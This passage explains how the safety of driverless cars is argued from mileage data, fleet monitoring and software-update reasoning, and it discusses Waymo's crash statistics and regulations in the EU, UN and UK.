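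One possible reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one is that the developers used better methods. Better methods usually produce better products, but this product may be unusually bad, or the old one may have been unusually good. Another possible reason is that the developers added an independent safety monitor and changed nothing else. Any situation that makes the new version fail would then have made the old one fail too, so the new version is no worse, however safe the old one was.

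Zhao and colleagues considered an assessor who is 80% sure that a new version is no worse than the old one, but doesn't say whether this confidence holds however safe the old one was. For this assessor, as the old version drives further without a death, the distance the new one must drive first falls and then rises without limit. An extremely long record without a death can only come from an extremely safe car. In the worst case, the assessor's 20% doubt is entirely about the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is too dangerous, and the long record makes that possibility more likely.

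Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that the problem disappears if the belief holds whatever the old version's failure rate, which they call unconditional improvement. Once the old version has driven far enough, the assessor's confidence in the improvement replaces θ in the formula for a single car. An assessor who is 95% sure of the improvement can then be 95% sure, before the new version has driven at all, that it meets its limit. One who is only 90% sure still needs the familiar 69 million miles from the new version, and a billion more miles by the old version would not reduce that.

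Doubt about safety accumulates with each update. If an assessor is 99% sure that each update does no harm and the doubts are unrelated, confidence that none of them did harm falls to 95.1% after five updates and 94.1% after six. New driving can restore that confidence, but only if each version stays on the road long enough.

The assumption that retraining a network is always an improvement is especially hard to justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old network makes 100 dangerous errors in a million situations and the monitor catches 90. The retrained network makes only 50, but they are of a less familiar kind and the monitor catches 30. The number of uncaught errors has then doubled from 10 to 20, even though the network makes half as many errors. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their results to the time between significant updates or changes in the driving environment.

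### When the cars move to a new city

Moving to a new city raises the same problem even if the software stays the same. The old record still applies if the old city was harder. For example, if a recogniser misses more signs in rain, a limit demonstrated in a wet city also holds in a drier one, but not the other way round.

Salako and colleagues make this argument about test environments that developers have deliberately made stressful. It requires the system to perform as well in each type of situation in one place as in the other, so that only the proportions of those situations change. If the drier city has a kind of junction that the wetter one lacks, the old record contains no evidence about how the system handles it.

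### Watching the assumptions

Counting accidents reveals a problem only after someone may have been hurt, so BMW also watches for earlier signs. Werling and colleagues give three reasons why the risk calculation could fail in use: the engineers may have overlooked a hazard scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and traffic may change over time, perhaps because of the automated cars themselves.

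In their example, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, such as a stop in the lane when the driver doesn't take over. If these events cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, criteria set in advance require BMW to shut the function down there immediately, which narrows its operating scope after release.

Clusters of these manoeuvres show up much sooner than injuries. Suppose a stretch of road normally has ten a month. By chance alone, it would have 25 or more in only about one month in 20,000. But a team watching 5,000 such stretches would still get a false alarm about every four months, so the alarm criteria need to be set carefully. This monitoring also misses a car that fails to detect an obstacle and drives on.

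A safety performance indicator connects such measurements to the assurance case. It is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has had an accident. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, likewise treats the safety case as something that developers update with feedback from operation. For the stop-sign recogniser, the indicators might look like this:

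| Claim in the assurance case | What the fleet could record | Threshold for review |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.00025 of sign encounters are abroad | GPS positions | A larger share |
| At most 0.00025 involve new signs or changed streets at home | Random images that people check | A larger share, or any official redesign |
| The monitor marks at least 30% of misses | Warnings at registered signs that the camera missed | A smaller share |
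| At most 0.002 of signs are missed without warning | Registered signs with neither a detection nor a warning | A larger share |

Testing the third claim takes far more driving than testing the first, because the developers have to collect misses. Comparing detections with a register also avoids wrong labels in the test set, though the register will have errors of its own. Herd and Heinemann's traffic-cone method is one way to update the level of confidence using such results.

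Safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as near misses or the number of times a human driver takes over. Leading indicators give results sooner, but someone has to show how they relate to accidents. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a decline in takeovers. Takeovers can become rarer because the car has improved or because drivers have come to trust it too much.

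### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis now provide far more evidence than anyone had when researchers first made these calculations. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million.

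Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published percentages and differences imply the approximate counts below. The intervals, newly calculated from those counts, allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

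| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Any airbag deployed | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. At the current benchmark rate, that would mean about two crashes where 12 would be expected, and an interval of roughly 40% to 98% for the reduction. The longer record has narrowed that range considerably.

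An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, by 68%. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was apparently an exception (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). Waymo's own figures cover a longer distance and may count different crashes, so the difference between its 82% and the study's 68% does not show that either is wrong.

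### Which targets the mileage supports

The record supports a strong claim about serious crashes. Waymo's cars had three in 271.3 million miles, which puts their rate below 2.9 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, compared with a benchmark of about 21. Even if the correct benchmark were half that, they would still be clearly safer than the average driver by this measure.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American rate used by the RAND study, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Showing that a car does at least as well takes 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it will have passed that distance soon afterwards. But a single death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it, unless the count considers fault. Showing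 that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than 130 years at the current pace.

The choice of benchmark also affects the comparison. The American death rate includes fast rural roads, while Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The record therefore supports claims about those roads but not about driving in general.

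The evidence for any single city is much weaker than the total. If Atlanta had the same benchmark rate as the five areas together, human drivers would average about 1.8 serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. A car no safer than they are would have a 16% chance of none. Supporting the claim from Atlanta alone would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. The same problem applies to each software version, which may have driven only a small share of the miles.

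None of this evidence could have existed before release. The RAND study's test fleet would have needed more than 12 years to drive as far, and the developers would have had to leave the software unchanged throughout for the result to apply directly. The driving itself was also risky, because cars only as safe as the benchmark would have had about 58 serious crashes while collecting these data.

### What regulators require

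Regulators do not wait for such a record, and few of them require a number. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles comes closest to requiring one. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, derived from accidents with existing vehicles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. Authorities also assess the safety documentation and audit the safety management system, and manufacturers must report on vehicles in service.

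Demonstrating the indicative figure at 95% confidence by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's whole record is about 11 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer can therefore use the figure to guide an argument made before release, but cannot confirm it by testing at that stage.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, relies on tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation and monitoring in service, and sets no maximum death rate. Werling and colleagues cite the regulation as a reason for BMW's fleet monitoring. The United Nations has also been drafting broader rules for automated driving that combine a safety case with an audited safety management system, tests and in-service reporting.

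Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act gives no figure, but this standard is higher than the safety of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's comparison with average drivers therefore isn't a direct test of the British standard. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform.

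HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, proposed a regulatory process with two approvals, one for the vehicle and one for the place where it will operate. Monitoring would then check the assumptions of the safety case and show where the operator has to act. Under this process, a move from Phoenix to Atlanta would need its own argument. TRL, a British transport research organisation, would also use the monitoring results to change the approval scheme itself, because the regulators' assumptions can be wrong too.
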